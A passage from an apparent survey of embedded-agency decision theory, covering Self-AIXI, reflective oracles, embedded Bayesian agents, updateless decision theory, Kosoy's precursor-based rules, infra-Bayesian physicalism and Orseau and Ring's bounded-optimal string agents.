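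One of these assumptions is especially important. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates it with an agent that wants to swim from one island to another. The agent swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1, and drowning is worth 0, and the self-model assigns a probability of 0.4 to swimming. Jumping in is then worth 0.4, so the agent stays where it is and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would assume that it will make the best choice in the water, so it would value jumping in at 1 and jump.

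Catt and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring, roughly, that the agent does not lose much more by relying on its self-model after an unusual action than after its usual ones. Wyeth thinks this comes close to assuming the conclusion. But an agent built to trust itself completely could no longer foresee that damage to its hardware would change what it does.

The proof also requires Self-AIXI's actual policy to be among the policies it considers, and Catt and colleagues gave no example of a set of hypotheses for which this is true.

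### Reflective oracles

The missing condition is an instance of the grain of truth, which requires the true process, including the agent itself, to be among the agent's hypotheses. If it is, a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins ensures that the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even when other agents are learning and changing. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used this theorem in 1993 to show that players in a repeated game who have a grain of truth eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium.

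*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why the condition is hard to meet. Suppose two players each have a list of policies the other might follow, and each plays the best response to its own list. The first player's best response may not be on the second player's list. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Adding that response changes the first player's policy in turn. The players need a list that already contains the best responses to itself.

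Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to construct a reflective oracle in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A standard example determines whether a program will halt, but only for programs that do not consult the oracle. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that consult the same oracle. Given a machine $T$ and a number $q$, it answers whether $T$ returns 1 with probability greater than $q$. If the probability is exactly $q$, the oracle may answer at random.

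The random answers prevent the contradiction that made `predict` fail in the earlier example. Suppose that `Contrary` queries a reflective oracle about whether `Contrary` returns C with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, `Contrary` would always return D and the answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, `Contrary` returns C with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

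An agent can use the oracle to compare expected rewards and let the oracle choose at random when two actions are equally good. The agent is then a machine with access to the oracle. If its hypotheses include every environment that such a machine can generate, they include environments that contain agents like itself. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this in 2016 to solve the grain-of-truth problem for a version of AIXI. They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means that a program can approximate their answers ever more closely, but there is no general way to tell when an approximation is close enough. Wyeth and Hutter regard this "reflective AIXI" as an excellent and perhaps underrated approach, but they see its unlimited computing power as a serious limitation.

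Reflective AIXI can model copies of itself elsewhere in the world, but like AIXI, it treats its own actions as inputs. Wyeth therefore applies the oracle to the joint history of actions and percepts and calls the resulting agent self-reflective AIXI. This agent plans one step ahead, like Self-AIXI, and its hypotheses include its own policy, so the convergence theorem applies to it.

Wyeth has the agent plan only one step mainly so that it doesn't have to assume it will control its later actions. He gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI would keep going back to those rooms, as it would to the workbench with the magnet. Self-reflective AIXI predicts its actions from its record, so it can learn that they go wrong there. It doesn't need the recalculated history that Wyeth's earlier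 agent needed.

Wyeth shows that, given a reflective oracle, one joint distribution and two separate ones assign every history the same probability up to a constant factor, so the choice between them matters less here than one might expect. An agent that starts with separate distributions can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and one that starts with a joint distribution can learn that it is not. He also hoped to prove that an agent confident enough in its own future choices acts almost optimally, but he later found a gap in the proof and now doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

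### Embedded Bayesian agents

Meulemans and colleagues develop the joint approach furthest. Their agents have hypotheses about universes, where a universe is a probability distribution over complete histories that covers both the agent and everything it interacts with. If $\rho$ is the weighted mixture of these universes, it splits into two parts at each step:

$$\rho(a_t, e_t \mid h_{t-1}) = \rho(a_t \mid h_{t-1}) \times \rho(e_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

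The first factor is the self-model, which predicts the agent's next action, and the second is the environment model, which predicts the percept that follows. To choose how to act, the agent replaces the self-model with a policy $\pi$ and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. Meulemans and colleagues call the result the embedded best response.

An agent that follows the embedded best response predicts its own action with its self-model but doesn't use the prediction when choosing, which is how Levi thought a deliberating agent should treat such probabilities. If the agent has a grain of truth, its self-model still converges to the policy it actually follows.

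Unlike a dualist that plans with an ordinary environment model, the embedded agent also updates its beliefs about the world on its own actions. Even so, for every embedded best response, one can construct a dualist that behaves identically by giving it the environment model $\rho(e_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$ as its only hypothesis. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this but object that such a dualist would be certain of its environment, whereas the embedded agent is uncertain which universe it is in. This difference would matter for agents that explore to reduce their uncertainty.

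Moreover, if the agent's initial beliefs treat its policy $\pi$ and its environment $\nu$ as independent, it acts exactly like an ordinary dualist with the corresponding beliefs about environments. Any difference in behaviour must therefore come from a correlation in those beliefs, which Meulemans and colleagues measure by

$$S = \log \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

For instance, an agent may think that it and its partner are each equally likely to be cautious or bold. If the two were independent, the probability that both are cautious would be 0.25. If the agent instead gives this a probability of 0.4, $S$ is positive for that combination. The agent then expects a similar partner to act as it does.

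Meulemans and colleagues argue that such correlations follow from a preference for simple hypotheses. A universe with two copies of one program is simpler than a universe with two unrelated programs of the same length, because the program only has to be described once. They prove that under Solomonoff's universal prior, which favours short descriptions, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

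They also define agents that do use the self-model. A $k$-step planner maximises over its next $k$ actions and assumes that it will behave as the self-model predicts afterwards. It is the joint counterpart of Self-AIXI, and its behaviour approaches that of a full planner under similar assumptions. One of these is the assumption that the swimmer violates, which Meulemans and colleagues find can fail for Solomonoff's prior.

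| Agent | Predicts its own actions | Its actions change its beliefs about the rest of the world | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | No | Full |
| Reflective AIXI | No | No | Full |
| Self-AIXI | Yes, separately | No | One step, then the self-model |
| Joint AIXI | Yes | Yes | Full |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Yes | Yes | One step, then the self-model |
| Embedded best response | Yes | Yes | Full, without the self-model |
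| $k$-step planner | Yes | Yes | $k$ steps, then the self-model |

All the convergence results assume a grain of truth. To provide it, Meulemans and colleagues extend the method of reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions. They also prove that an alternative exists, which they call the reflective universal inductor. This predictor can reason consistently about universes in which other agents use the same predictor, and its hypotheses include every computable universe. Like AIXI, it is an ideal that no one could run as a program.

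### Playing against a copy

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself and has proof that the other player is a copy. With the payoffs used so far, a dualist defects and earns 1. An embedded agent reasons that its copy will make the same choice it does, so it cooperates and earns 2. Unlike a FairBot, it doesn't need to prove anything about its opponent's code.

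Meulemans and colleagues also consider two identical agents that don't know they are copies. They play repeatedly, see each other's moves, and care only about the present round. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being its copy and $1-\alpha$ to the other being an independent draw from the same collection of deterministic policies. Let $p$ be the current probability that the other is a copy. The expected payoffs are the same as against an opponent that reads the agent's program with probability $p$ and matches its move, so the agent again cooperates when $p$ exceeds one half. Unlike that opponent, neither player here sees the other's code, so an agent's move is only evidence of what the other will do.

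If $\alpha$ is below one half, both agents start by defecting, and each round of identical moves makes it more likely that they are copies. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects in the first $k$ rounds against an opponent that does the same. Two independent players must each happen to have such a policy, but copies need it only once, so after $k$ rounds of mutual defection

$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

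Suppose $\alpha = 0.3$. If $m_k$ is 0.6 after one round and 0.4 after two, $p$ rises from 0.30 to 0.42 and then to 0.52, and the agents cooperate from the third round onwards. But if half the prior weight is on policies that never stop defecting, $m_k$ never drops below 0.5 and $p$ never exceeds 0.46, so the agents defect forever.

### Equilibria and the actions nobody takes

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so Meulemans and colleagues define a new concept, the subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs match the actual course of play. They prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in infinitely repeated games where every agent sees all the moves.

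The theorem also requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every finite history and every next action some positive probability. Without it, the agent would have EDT's problem with actions it is certain not to take. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this condition, but the condition doesn't ensure sensible expectations. Suppose an agent is almost certain that it and its copy will cooperate, and thinks it might defect only because of the random universe. When it considers defecting, it expects to be in that universe, where its opponent cooperates half the time. Its expected payoff from defecting would then be $\tfrac12 \times 3 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 2$, the same as from cooperating, so it would have no reason to prefer cooperation. Similarly, the agent in the previous section expected to be malfunctioning whenever it considered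 the right-hand path.

In the limit, the probability of the unchosen action can reach zero, which leaves its expected payoff undefined. Meulemans and colleagues then define this expectation using a sequence of models that approach the final one. In their example, model $r$ gives mutual cooperation a probability of $1 - \epsilon_r$ and mutual defection a probability of $\epsilon_r$, with $\epsilon_r$ shrinking to zero. In every model, an agent that defects expects the other player to defect too. This remains true in the limit, so cooperation is the best response. A different sequence could assign $\epsilon_r$ to the agent defecting alone and approach the same final model, but the agent would then expect a payoff of 3 from defecting. An agent can therefore predict both players' actions accurately and still reach opposite conclusions about what it should do, depending on the sequence.

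Meulemans and colleagues remove this freedom by defining a second concept, the embedded equilibrium, in which one shared distribution determines what every agent should expect from actions that no agent takes. Agents with the same mixture $\rho$ approach such an equilibrium in repeated games. But the shared distribution comes from outside the theory, for example from genetic kinship or from a designer who makes an agent play itself.

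Subjective embedded equilibrium rules out almost nothing once the agents also have to learn about their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is then such an equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any departure from its present policy would bring disaster. It therefore never departs from the policy and never observes anything that contradicts the belief.

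A dualist can also cooperate in this wider setting. Meulemans and colleagues describe a dualist whose hypotheses include an environment that copies its move. When it plays against its twin, it starts to cooperate under the same condition on $\alpha$ as the embedded agent, because it believes its move causes the other player's. This belief is false, since the players move independently, but the twin's moves never contradict it. This fits Wyeth's finding that joint and separate beliefs differ little when the set of hypotheses is large enough. Meulemans and colleagues reply that a high initial probability for a copying environment would be hard to justify, whereas a universe with two identical agents is simple.

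*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) shows precisely what a joint model leaves out by comparing the smallest models that make the best possible predictions for three tasks. An environment model predicts observations for every possible series of actions, an agent model predicts actions for every possible series of observations, and a joint model predicts only what happens when this agent interacts with this environment.

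In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss and the other leaves it alone. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. If the readings are 90% accurate, one reading of 1 makes the agent 90% sure that the bit is 1, two make it 98.8% sure, and three make it 99.9% sure. An agent could leave the bit alone for any number of steps, so the environment model needs infinitely many states to track the agent's possible beliefs. But this agent never leaves the bit alone more than twice before resetting it, so the joint model needs only five states.

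The joint model fully determines a restricted environment model, which covers only the actions that the agent might take and returns a failure symbol for all others. Baltieri and colleagues note that if the agent's policy is deterministic, only one action is possible after each history. A perfect joint model of such an agent therefore contains no information about what would follow from any other action. An agent that uses a joint model to choose its actions must get this information from somewhere else, such as hypotheses that it has nearly ruled out.

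### Must the code be an output?

An embedded Bayesian agent's self-model can become as accurate as any prediction can be, even though the agent chooses only actions. This counts against the view that an agent must have its code among its outputs to have correct beliefs about itself. There could be two reasons for holding that view, and the example of these agents is a much better reply to one than to the other.

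One reason to object to dualism is that a dualist agent ignores how other agents' behaviour depends on its own policy. An embedded agent can account for this if its initial beliefs link its policy to their behaviour, as its cooperation with a copy of itself shows. This should largely satisfy a critic who has only this concern, though the problem of actions that the agent never takes remains.

The other reason is that the world may respond to the program itself, as `LineCounter` does when it cooperates only with short programs. Suppose an embedded agent with a long program plays against `LineCounter` repeatedly. The agent soon learns that `LineCounter` always defects, so it defects too, predicts both moves correctly, and earns 1 per round. Its calculation compares only actions, so it leaves out the 3 that `Constant` would earn.

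Before it has learned this, the agent may even wrongly treat its action as evidence about its code. Suppose it doesn't know how long its program is, and believes the program is short with probability 0.9 if it cooperates and 0.2 if it defects. It then expects $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ from cooperating and $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.4$ from defecting, so it cooperates. But its program is long, and cooperating doesn't change that, so `LineCounter` defects and the agent earns 0.

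The agent's initial beliefs are also part of its program. In the game between unwitting copies, an agent with $\alpha = 0.6$ cooperates with its copy from the first round and earns 2 per round. An agent with $\alpha = 0.3$ and half of its prior weight on policies that never stop defecting earns 1 per round. It may come to predict its own defection perfectly, but no action it takes can change the $\alpha$ it started with. Meulemans and colleagues recognise that an embedded agent's true universe depends on its planning method and its prior, because both help to determine its policy. But the agent chooses neither. A defender of the dualist can answer, as in the opening game, that the programmer caused the lower payoff.

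An embedded agent also does not need to know its own code to predict its behaviour. Wyeth asks what would happen if self-reflective AIXI read its source code, and presumes that it would become certain of its future decisions. It would never have to divide by zero, because it gives every finite history a positive probability. But the probability of the actions it now expects not to take could become extremely small, and he leaves open what the agent would then expect to happen if it took them.

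## Deciding for every place where the program runs

An agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT) has its own source code from the start and uses it to work out which parts of the world its decision affects. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program S. It receives an input X, which holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. S can't choose Y by running S, because the question is what S should be, so it works out what would follow if S returned each possible Y on input X.

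Some consequences are direct, as when a program calls S with input X, receives Y and continues from there. Others are logical. If a program never calls S but calls a different subroutine that always returns the same output as S, choosing Y also determines that subroutine's output. If the subroutine returns only the first bit of S's output, choosing Y still determines part of what happens.

Dai treats the physical universe as one more program, with S running somewhere inside it. S may not know which program that is, so its designer gives it a list of world programs and a utility function $u$ that ranks the ways they could run. Let $E$ be a complete record of how every program on the list runs, and let $\Pr_Y(E)$ be the probability of that record on the supposition that S returns Y. S then returns

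$$Y^* = \arg\max_Y \sum_E \Pr\nolimits_Y(E)\,u(E)$$

Dai left two parts of this design open. The probabilities come from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which would have to solve the problem of logical counterfactuals, and nobody knew how to write it. Someone would also have to translate preferences about physical things into preferences about how programs run.

### Two copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma

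Suppose S receives the input "play" and has only one world program on its list:

```
def world():
    first = S("play")
    second = S("play")
    return payoff(first, second)
```

S inspects the program and finds two calls to itself with the input it has received. If S returns C on this input, both calls give C and `world` returns 2. If S returns D, both calls give D and `world` returns 1. S therefore returns C. The dualist would have changed `first` and kept `second` fixed. S doesn't know which of the two players it is, and it doesn't need to, because it decides for both.

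S can also cooperate with an opponent that is not an exact copy. Suppose the second player is T, a program with a different text, and S assigns probability 0.9 to T making the same move as S, whichever move that is. Cooperating then earns $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ on average, and defecting earns $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.2$, so S cooperates. If the probability is only 0.7, the averages are 1.4 and 1.6, and S defects. CliqueBot would defect against T in both cases because the texts differ.

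Copies with different inputs are harder to coordinate. Suppose two copies must leave a room by different doors, and one receives the input "1" and the other "2". The value of the left door to the first copy depends on what S returns for "2", which the other copy is still working out. The 2010 revision of UDT solves this by having S choose a whole policy, such as "left for 1, right for 2". Because both copies run the same search, they find the same policy.

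S also never discards a world program because of what it has observed, which is why the theory is called updateless. Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that starts with $100 and would pay ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while one that would refuse always ends up with $100. After seeing heads, an agent that dismissed the tails case would refuse, but S pays because its calculation still includes the run in which the coin lands tails.

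Such an agent can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, the agent knows that an urn started with five red balls and five white ones, and it must state the probability that the next ball drawn will be red. The policy with the best average score gives 1/2 for the first ball and, if that ball is red, 4/9 for the second, just as ordinary updating does.

### What the supposition leaves fixed

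UDT ties the agent's output to its code because every run of the same computation must give the same result. But when S supposes that it returns C, it changes only the result of running S and leaves the code of S as it is.

This matters when the opponent is `LineCounter`, which cooperates with programs of three lines or fewer. Suppose S has 200 lines. The world program now contains a call that counts them and gets 200 whatever S returns. S correctly concludes that `LineCounter` will defect, so that cooperating would earn S 0 and defecting would earn it 1. S returns D and earns 1, whereas `Constant` earned 3. Under Taylor's proposal of policy-dependent source code, the agent would assume different source code for each policy, but UDT has no such step.

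The designer chooses the text of S, and the designer's interests may differ from what S's own reasoning recommends. In one case from the discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, two people each design an AI, and the two AIs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. If the designers would defect in such a game themselves, they would presumably want their AIs to defect too, even if that meant adding an exception to UDT.

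One commenter suggested the rule "do what my creator would want me to do", which would need no exceptions. On receiving X, S would work out what its creator would have entered for X in a giant table of best outputs, given enough time and computing power. Another commenter nicknamed this "pass the buck" decision theory. Vanessa Kosoy later turned a similar idea into equations, starting from a problem in which an agent using UDT earns less than one using a simpler theory.

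### The anti-Newcomb problem

In *Identity and quining in UDT*, Kosoy asks why an AI should locate itself in the world by its source code alone. Its builders know where it is, for instance inside a particular robot, and have no obvious reason to let it regard something else as itself merely because that thing has the same code.

Her example changes one detail of Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the boxes in the usual way, but it always simulates a UDT agent, whoever is playing:

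```
def anti_newcomb():
    opaque = 1000000 if UDT("boxes") == "one box" else 0
    if player("boxes") == "one box":
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

If the player is a UDT agent, both calls run the same program on the same input, so the player and the simulated agent make the same choice. If they take one box, the player wins $1,000,000. If they take both, the opaque box is empty and the player wins $1,000. The UDT agent therefore takes one box, as in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent takes both boxes. It wins $1,001,000 because the simulated UDT agent took one box, which caused the predictor to fill the opaque box.

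An earlier LessWrong post, *Problematic Problems for TDT*, posed the same problem for timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's predecessor to FDT. The post presented it as a challenge to theories that were supposed to beat CDT whenever another agent can read or predict the player.

The loss of $1,000 is small, but Kosoy points out that a UDT agent facing this problem would rewrite itself if it could. The predictor simulates the original UDT program whether or not the agent rewrites itself, so a replacement that takes both boxes earns $1,000 more. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski says that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them. UDT therefore does not tile in a world with this predictor.

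### Reasoning from the standpoint of the precursor

Kosoy argues that source code gives an agent too little information about what it is, and that the agent should also use information about its origin. She calls the program that created the agent the precursor, $P$. The precursor may be an AI designer or an earlier version of the agent, and its output, $P()$, is the agent's program. A third program, $U$, represents the universe and returns a numerical utility.

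In this notation, the usual form of UDT is

$$A(x) = f^*(x), \quad \text{where } f^* = \arg\max_f \mathbb{E}\,[\,U() \mid A \text{ computes } f\,]$$

For every function $f$ from inputs to outputs, the agent $A$ calculates the utility it expects, supposing that its own program computes $f$. This expectation accounts for the agent's uncertainty about what the various programs return. The agent then applies the function with the highest expected utility to the input $x$ it has received. Because $A$ appears in its own definition, the agent needs a quine to obtain its code.

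Kosoy first replaces "$A$ computes $f$" with "the precursor's output computes $f$". This removes the need for a quine, but it doesn't reliably solve the anti-Newcomb problem. If the predictor simulates an agent that follows the new rule, the player may suspect that its precursor also produced an agent of that type. The precursor's output taking one box would then be evidence that the simulated agent does too, and for some settings the player takes one box again.

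Her next version breaks this connection by having the agent imagine that the precursor wrote a lookup table, a program that merely lists an output for every input:

$$A(x) = f^*(x), \quad \text{where } f^* = \arg\max_f \mathbb{E}\,[\,U() \mid P() = \text{Table}_f\,]$$

In the anti-Newcomb problem, the predictor simulates a reasoning agent. A table doesn't reason, so supposing that it outputs "one box" gives no information about what the simulated agent would do. The agent therefore expects the same contents in the opaque box whichever table it considers, so it takes both boxes and wins $1,001,000. If the predictor instead runs the precursor and then simulates the program it produces, the problem becomes Newcomb's problem. If the agent supposes that the precursor wrote a "one box" table, it then expects the predictor to simulate that table and fill the box, so it takes only the opaque box.

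A lookup table for every possible input would be astronomically large, so Kosoy lets the agent consider arbitrary programs instead. The calculation might then never end, because the best program might follow the same rule and start the same search. She therefore adds a time limit, so the agent spends part of its time searching for the best program and the rest running that program on its input. It accounts for the delay by imagining that the precursor wrote a program that waits for the length of the search and then starts.

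In another version, the agent considers only the input $x$ it actually received. It supposes that its program begins with an instruction to return $y$ if the input is $x$, and compares the possible values of $y$. This saves effort but fails in many problems where the outputs for different inputs must be coordinated, such as the choice between two doors.

An agent can use the table, time-limited or single-input version without access to its own source code, but it needs a description of its precursor. Kosoy's final version adds the instruction to the front of the agent's own program, much like the minimal edit suggested to Taylor, so the agent needs a quine again. She thinks people intuitively seem to lack access to their own code, so the other versions fit them better. For an AI with human designers, however, a formal description of the precursor would have to include a model of the programmer.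 Kosoy considered this unrealistic and planned to replace the programmer with a generic precursor, defined from a specification of the AI's hardware and a weighted average over possible theories of physics.

These rules include the agent's text in what it supposes, but the supposed text may differ from its actual text. When the table version plays against `LineCounter`, it expects `LineCounter` to cooperate, because a table for this game fits in two lines. It calculates that defecting will earn 3 and returns D. But the program that carried out this calculation is much longer than three lines, so `LineCounter` defects and the agent earns 1. UDT also earned 1, but it predicted this correctly.

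### Which agent the precursor should build

The objection behind the proton-beam example, that somebody can design a problem to defeat any algorithm, applies here too. A sharper dispute concerned a predictor that simulates an agent following Kosoy's own rule:

| Agent the predictor simulates | Its choice | Winnings of a player who takes one box | Winnings of a player who takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
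| UDT | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Kosoy's rule | Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

In the second case, an agent that follows Kosoy's rule wins only $1,000. A commenter, Manfred, asked why the agent shouldn't take one box, since $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. If the correct theory prescribed taking one box, the simulated agent would follow it and the predictor would fill the box.

Kosoy replied that the precursor cannot change what her rule prescribes. It can only choose which program to build, and because the simulated agent takes both boxes, no program can win more than $1,000. If the rule prescribed taking one box, every player would find the opaque box full, so a precursor would do better to build a program that took both, and the rule would no longer be the best one to build. Manfred answered, accurately, that she was looking for a fixed point, a rule that recommends itself, while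 he was looking for the rule that earns the most. Under Kosoy's standard, a correct rule can leave the agents that follow it with $1,000 even if they would have received $1,000,000 had player and simulation both followed a different rule.

Another reader questioned Kosoy's remedy of private randomness, because the predictor could work out the agent's probabilities and penalise those. Kosoy answered that an agent can avoid a penalty on one set of probabilities by choosing another. She then described a harder case, in which the predictor runs copies of both the player and an agent that follows the correct theory, and penalises a close match. She proposed that the precursor give the agent a secret random password, which all its copies would share but the predictor could not use. Her critic thought this defeated the purpose of having a predictor. Kosoy replied that Newcomb's problem would still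 be permitted.

### Copies with different origins

A second objection is that identifying an agent by its origin gives up cooperation with copies, UDT's main advantage in program games. Kosoy answered that two agents whose precursors are symmetric will still cooperate, because if one precursor wrote a cooperative program, the other did too. She added that the time-limited version can also cooperate with an ordinary UDT agent, because the programs it considers include UDT agents.

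Under Kosoy's rules, an agent does not cooperate with a copy that exists by coincidence. Suppose two unrelated programmers happen to write identical agents. From either programmer's standpoint, the other agent's move doesn't depend on her own code, so a program that defects earns 1 more. Both agents defect and earn 1 each, whereas two UDT agents would have earned 2 each. Kosoy accepts this result because a precursor that used UDT would not build a UDT agent in such a situation. Someone who judges a theory by how well its followers do against each other will find this a serious drawback.

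Dai connected the issue to an old puzzle about an AI built by humans that meets an alien AI in space. Each side can build up arms or refrain, with payoffs like those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If most agents in the universe use UDT, they should be willing to cooperate with a randomly chosen agent. But humans do not yet use UDT, so they might do better to build an AI that exploits this willingness. Dai concluded that, under Kosoy's rules, the human-built AI's choice would depend on how strongly it thought its designer's decisions correlated with the alien designer's. He thought this made sense as long as the AI did not already know what its designer had done.

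### A successor that can simulate its precursor

That condition may fail if the successor has more computing power than its precursor, because the successor could run the precursor and learn exactly which program it wrote. Suppose it finds that the precursor wrote a 200-line reasoning agent. It would then have to work out what to expect if the precursor had written a lookup table, even though it knows this is false. Dai had hoped that decision theory could avoid such suppositions. Moving from the agent's output to the precursor's output therefore does not remove the problem of logical counterfactuals, which Manfred had always considered the main difficulty.

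Kosoy suggested that the successor could limit itself to its precursor's computing power when it estimates what to expect. It could still use its extra power to compare more options and, in the time-limited version, to run the program it selects. The precursor cannot simulate itself, so its output remains uncertain at that depth of analysis. Kosoy added that she needed to think more about this.

A similar difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem if the agent can simulate the predictor. Once the agent knows what the opaque box contains, taking both boxes looks better by $1,000, and a predictor that can foresee this leaves the box empty. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* examines a formal model in which one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms, so each can in some sense predict the other. A UDT agent that searches for proofs takes one box for the right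 reasons in one of the post's two cases but takes both in the other, so knowing more about the predictor can leave a UDT agent with less money.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy's later work again uses source code to let the agent identify itself. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2021) develop a theory whose hypotheses are about both the state of the physical world and what every program returns. Those programs include the agent's own, $G$, whose text the agent can obtain with a quine. For any history $h$, $G(h)$ is the action that the agent's code selects after $h$.

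The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a way to analyse learning when the agent cannot assume that its environment is among its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent works with a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst case across the set. It can therefore leave the results of its own program entirely open instead of assigning them definite probabilities. Kosoy holds that an agent's counterfactuals are meaningful only if it is uncertain in this way about its own future behaviour. This is close to Levi's view that deliberation crowds out prediction, though her reasoning is different.

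To find itself, the agent asks where the universe runs $G$. The underlying philosophy, according to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), is that whether something exists depends on whether the universe carries out a particular computation, anywhere and in any way. Roughly, the universe has run a program if its physical history would have been different had the program returned something else. If nobody had multiplied 7 by 9 or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid, nothing in the world would depend on the product.

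Suppose the agent wonders whether a machine in the next room runs $G$ on some history for which $G$ could return C or D. If the machine's lamp turns green for C and red for D, the lamp shows what $G$ returned, so the universe has run it. If the lamp is green either way, it is no evidence that anything ran $G$. In an intermediate case, the lamp is green with probability 0.9 if $G$ returns C and 0.2 if it returns D. The two distributions then overlap by 0.2 for green and 0.1 for red, or 0.3 in total, and Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the universe did not run $G$ is at most 0.3.

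The bridge transform is the mathematical operation that performs this test. It replaces the bridge hypotheses that Bensinger's agent needed to connect its sensations to a physical object. A hypothesis may contain no copy of the agent, one copy or many. AIXI assumes that it exists, but a physicalist agent gives more influence to hypotheses under which something is likely to run its program. Hypotheses with so many copies that every possible history occurs usually have little influence on its choice, because the same things happen whatever it does.

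The original theory could express certainty that the universe runs a program, but not that it doesn't, so every hypothesis allowed for additional, undetected copies of the agent. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* revises the bridge transform to remove this restriction.

Under UDT, an agent evaluating a policy $\pi$ supposes that $G$ follows $\pi$ on every history. Kosoy and Appel reject this because it makes the agent responsible for copies with false memories. For example, someone might run $G$ with a forged record of pressing a button yesterday, which $G$ would never have done. An agent that had to allow for such copies could not trust its own memory and so could not learn. They therefore require $G(h) = \pi(h)$ only if $h$ is a real memory, meaning the universe also ran $G$ at every earlier step of $h$ and $G$ returned the recorded actions. The agent's computer must also have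 been working correctly. They call this definition tentative.

This test excludes copies with forged pasts, but it doesn't depend on who built the copy or why. A predictor's simulation that runs $G$ from the beginning, with no forged memories, appears to pass. If so, a physicalist agent would treat the simulation in the anti-Newcomb problem as itself and take one box, the choice that led Kosoy to propose identification by origin.

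The text of $G$ also stays fixed while the agent compares policies. If the world contains `LineCounter`, the number of lines in $G$ is another computational fact, and no choice of $\pi$ changes it. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that treating code and policy as independent is artificial, since the code determines the policy. They add a separate measure for comparing programs.

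## Choosing the program instead of the output

The measure for programs in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* continues an older line of work that evaluates programs directly, without an output channel. Suppose a designer can write any text into a robot's memory. The designer calculates the expected utility of starting the robot with each text and ranks the texts by that value. Such a ranking can distinguish `Constant` from `Compare` when the opponent is `LineCounter`, even though both programs always defect.

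### A string of bits that the world computes

Orseau and Ring proposed the most radical version in 2012. They built on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 1995 definition of bounded optimality, in which the goal is to find the best program for a particular computer. The computer runs the program for a fixed time in each cycle, such as a hundredth of a second, and sends a default action if the program hasn't finished.

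Orseau and Ring first let the program output the text of its successor along with each action. This agent has its code among its outputs, but its environment still receives only the actions, so the environment can't contain `LineCounter`. The agent can rewrite itself to act better within its limits of time and memory, but it gains nothing from how its code looks to others.

They then let the environment change the agent's code and memory. The agent only proposes its next program, and the environment determines which one runs, as it did for the agents that Ring and Orseau studied in 2011. In the last model, the environment also does the computing, so the agent runs only as fast as the environment allows.

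By this stage the agent is a string of bits in some region of the world. Let $s_1$ be the string that the programmers write there and $s_t$ the contents of the region at step $t$. In slightly adapted notation, the best string is

$$s^* = \arg\max_{|s_1| \le l} V(s_1)$$

$$V(s_1 \ldots s_{t-1}) = \sum_{s_t} \rho(s_t \mid s_1 \ldots s_{t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(s_1 \ldots s_t) + V(s_1 \ldots s_t)\bigr]$$

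Here $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state of the region, $u$ is the utility, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step $t$. The limit $l$ is the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. Without it, the best string might be infinitely long. With a limit of 3 bits, there are 15 strings to compare, counting the empty one. The limit applies only to the first step, after which the string may grow.

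The formula contains no actions or observations. Orseau and Ring illustrate it with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and the utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders arrive from outside and can destroy the heart. If a passive string's heart survives each step with probability 0.9, it lasts 10 steps on average. If another string grows into something that can dodge gliders, and its heart survives each step with probability 0.99, the heart lasts 100 steps on average and the string ranks higher. That string need not contain a description of the utility it maximises.

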